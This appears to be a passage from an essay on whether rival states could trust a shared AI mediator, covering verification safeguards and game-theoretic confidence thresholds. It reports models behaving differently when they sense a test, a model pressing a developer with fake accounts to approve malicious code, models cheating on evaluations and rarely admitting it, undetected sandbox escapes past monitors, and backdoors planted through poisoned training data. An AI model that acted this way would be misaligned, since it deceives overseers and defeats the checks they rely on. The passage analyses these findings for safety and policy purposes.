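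A can't fix the problem by assuming that every AI is a little worse than it looks, because test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that respected warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that this was true of all six models in the study, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the gap is large. The models seem to have guessed wrongly what the test was for. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they realised it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

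An AI's suspicion that it is being tested can also do real harm. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. An AI negotiator that mistook a real ultimatum for an exercise could be as dangerous as a disloyal one.

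Newer models behaved better in AISI's reconstructions, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. Two hostile governments probably won't settle this kind of question if a developer and a friendly government's experts can't.

Some recent results are more encouraging. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time. These low rates may reflect real progress, but a rival who had seen peralice's result would want to know what the models did when they believed nobody was grading them.

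The developers' own safety case has the same weakness. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Limited ability offers little reassurance about AI negotiators, because optimists hope that very capable AIs will settle wars.

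### What the safeguards would prove

Attested hardware lets A detect a swapped model. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with the key. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the model it inspected. If the fingerprint also covers the instructions, B can't add a line to them without A noticing.

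That proves which program is running, but not whether the program is loyal or whether B is feeding it false information. A also has to trust whoever made the chip, and a state that keeps the chip in its own building can try to extract the key. The whole method depends on signatures that nobody can forge. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to new forms of cryptography in December 2026, after recent advances. A state that had secretly learned to forge signatures would benefit if its rival relied on them.

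Joint training would let both sides watch the AI being made. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this would help a lot. Auditors couldn't find the loyalty by questioning the finished model, but signs of it were visible in the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could pick out suspicious examples in samples of that data even when only about 3 percent of the data was harmful, though it raised more false alarms as the harmful share fell.

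A careful saboteur would use fewer examples. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 planted documents can be enough to put a backdoor in a model of up to 13 billion parameters. If the training data held 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would have about one chance in 4,000 of including any of the 250, so the two sides would have to check every document. Even then they might miss the sabotage. Other research Lamerton and Roger cite found that models can pass on traits through data that looks harmless, so A would have good reason to worry if B's AI wrote part of the training data.

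Joint custody means splitting the weights so that neither state can run or alter the model without the other's share. This stops B from replacing the model later. It doesn't fix a flaw that was there from the start, and the side that benefited from the flaw could block a repair. Either state could also stop the AI by withholding its share. If B had secretly kept a full copy, it could practise on that copy to learn which lies would deceive the AI.

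Outside inspectors could examine what the rivals won't show each other. METR's work with Anthropic gives some idea of how this works when the relationship is friendly. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto what they published, though it asked for no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of the company's private data. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of Anthropic's founders accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

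Rival states might borrow that disclosure rule, since it lets an inspector keep a secret while acknowledging that it exists. But they would have to agree on the inspectors. A state wouldn't accept a team whose report its rival could edit, and the rival wouldn't let foreigners publish how its military AI works. Inspectors would also face the same problem with tests as everyone else.

The remaining idea is to have separate AIs check one another. A and B would each have their own AI look for traps in every proposal and for signs of tampering in the shared AI. At least nobody would have to rely on an AI's account of its own behavior, which is weak evidence. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five leading models that AISI tested cheated, and that they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time when asked about it.

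AISI has also measured how well such monitoring works. In one simulation, 凤凰网 reports, a monitor could see what models did but couldn't read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64 percent of runs. When it tried to break out of the weakest restricted environment, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions, but giving slightly biased advice doesn't require complicated actions.

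Checkers help most if they have different weaknesses. If each of two AIs misses a trap 20 percent of the time, and they fail independently, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model, they may miss the same traps, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

### When bias makes a mediator believable

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) shows that neutrality, which seems an obvious requirement for a shared AI, can make a mediator less believable. The argument concerns a mediator who knows something about how ready one side is to fight and has to persuade the other to make a concession.

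The earlier example of A's demand shows why. A can ask for 0.65 of the prize, which B will always accept, or for 0.9, which leads to war if B's costs of fighting are low. High and low costs are equally likely. Suppose a mediator can identify B's costs with 80 percent accuracy. If its only goal is to avoid war, it will always favor a demand of 0.65, because even when B seems likely to give in, there is a one-in-five chance that it won't. So whatever the mediator finds, it will say that B is ready to fight. A knows this, ignores the warning and demands 0.9, and the risk of war stays at 50 percent.

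A mediator that wants A to do well has no reason to give false warnings. It will warn A only when it believes B would fight, so A can take the warning seriously, and the risk of war falls to 10 percent. The mediator can also care about peace. If it values A's gains as much as A does, it will still tell the truth as long as avoiding war is worth less to it than another 0.85 of the prize.

An AI trained above all to prevent conflict would therefore struggle to convince anyone to back down. A's leaders would be more likely to listen to their own AI, which is one reason to give each side a separate adviser even if they also share a mediator.

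Kydd's mediator can say whatever suits it, though. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model is useful despite being neutral because it follows fixed rules that both sides know. If A could verify that a shared AI had to report exactly what it found, A could believe it even if it favored neither side. A human mediator can't offer that kind of proof. Attested hardware could supply part of that proof by showing that the AI is running the agreed program, but someone would still have to show that the program makes the AI report honestly.

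### How sure a party has to be

None of these safeguards gives certainty, and a party may not need it. Suppose a deal is worth 0.6 to A if the AI is sound and 0.2 if somebody has subverted it, while refusing the deal is worth 0.45. If p is the probability that the AI is sound, A should accept when

0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) ≥ 0.45

which means that p must be at least 0.625. More generally,

required p = (value of refusing − value if subverted) / (value if sound − value if subverted)

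The optimists' strongest reply to all the doubts in this section is that refusing may become much less attractive. If A expects to fall hopelessly behind, refusing might be worth only 0.3, and A should accept if it thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that the AI is sound. If refusing is worth 0.2 or less, A does no worse by accepting, even if the AI is unsound. *Freeing Thucydides* argues along these lines that the deal only has to beat the alternative.

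The arithmetic is right, but at 25 percent confidence A thinks the AI is probably working for somebody else. A accepts out of desperation, so if B had subverted the AI, B would gain by making A's alternatives worse, for example by threatening war just before A had to decide. The two sides also have different thresholds. If B is the stronger state and refusing is worth 0.55 to it, B needs to be 87.5 percent sure of the AI. And A should compare the deal with its best alternative, which may not be refusal. If human diplomats could get A a settlement worth 0.5, A would need to be 75 percent sure.

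Limiting the damage also reduces how sure A needs to be that the AI hasn't been subverted. If A gives the AI less authority, or carries out the deal in stages, a subverted AI might leave A with 0.4 instead of 0.2. When refusing is worth 0.45, A needs to be only 25 percent sure, the same as in the desperate case. Even if these precautions reduced the value of a good deal from 0.6 to 0.55, A would need to be only about 33 percent sure. This seems to me a much better way to make a deal acceptable than waiting for the alternatives to get worse, though it won't work if the first stage is irreversible.

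The formula also shows that passing tests may be weak evidence that an AI is sound. Suppose A starts out 50 percent sure. A sound AI always passes A's tests, but a subverted one passes 90 percent of the time because it recognises them. After a pass, A should be about 53 percent sure, which is below the 62.5 percent it needs. To reach that level, the tests would have to catch at least 40 percent of subverted AIs. Repeating them won't help much if an AI that recognises one test recognises them all. A pass from auditors who never catch a subverted model, like those who didn't know whom Lamerton and Roger's models favoured, should leave A's confidence unchanged.

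### Whether people would accept it

Walmart's suppliers and the participants in the Habermas Machine experiment tended to prefer the AI to a human, but none of them were dealing with an enemy. In the Diplomacy games, where everyone expected betrayal, people were more suspicious of the AI, Cicero, than of one another, even though it seems to have broken its word less often than they did.

An AI may lose more trust than a person would for the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. Rivals might likewise refuse to use an AI mediator again after it misjudged one minor ceasefire, however good its record.

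A leader who accepted an AI's proposal would also have to defend it at home. The opposition would ask how anyone could know that the enemy hadn't tampered with the AI, and the leader could truthfully offer only a probability that it hadn't. Many people object to giving AI that much power at all. thezvi opposes handing the future over to AI and reports that many others said the same in late 2026, but expects strong pressure to do it anyway.

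Secrecy makes the leader's job harder. Hörner and colleagues' mediator prevents wars partly by not telling each side how strong the other is. If it advised A to accept an even split, A's leader couldn't tell parliament whether B was strong or weak, because the leader wouldn't know. A leader could avoid some of this difficulty by publishing the terms and defending them on their merits, as if a committee of diplomats had written the draft. That works for a border voters can see on a map, but less well for a treaty whose main protection is an AI that will watch B's missiles, because voters would then have to trust the AI as well as the terms.

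Kydd's reasoning may also apply to domestic politics. Voters have little reason to listen when a politician who always favours concessions says this one is necessary. They might believe a general who has spent a career preparing to fight B, especially if the general's own experts had tried and failed to break the AI.
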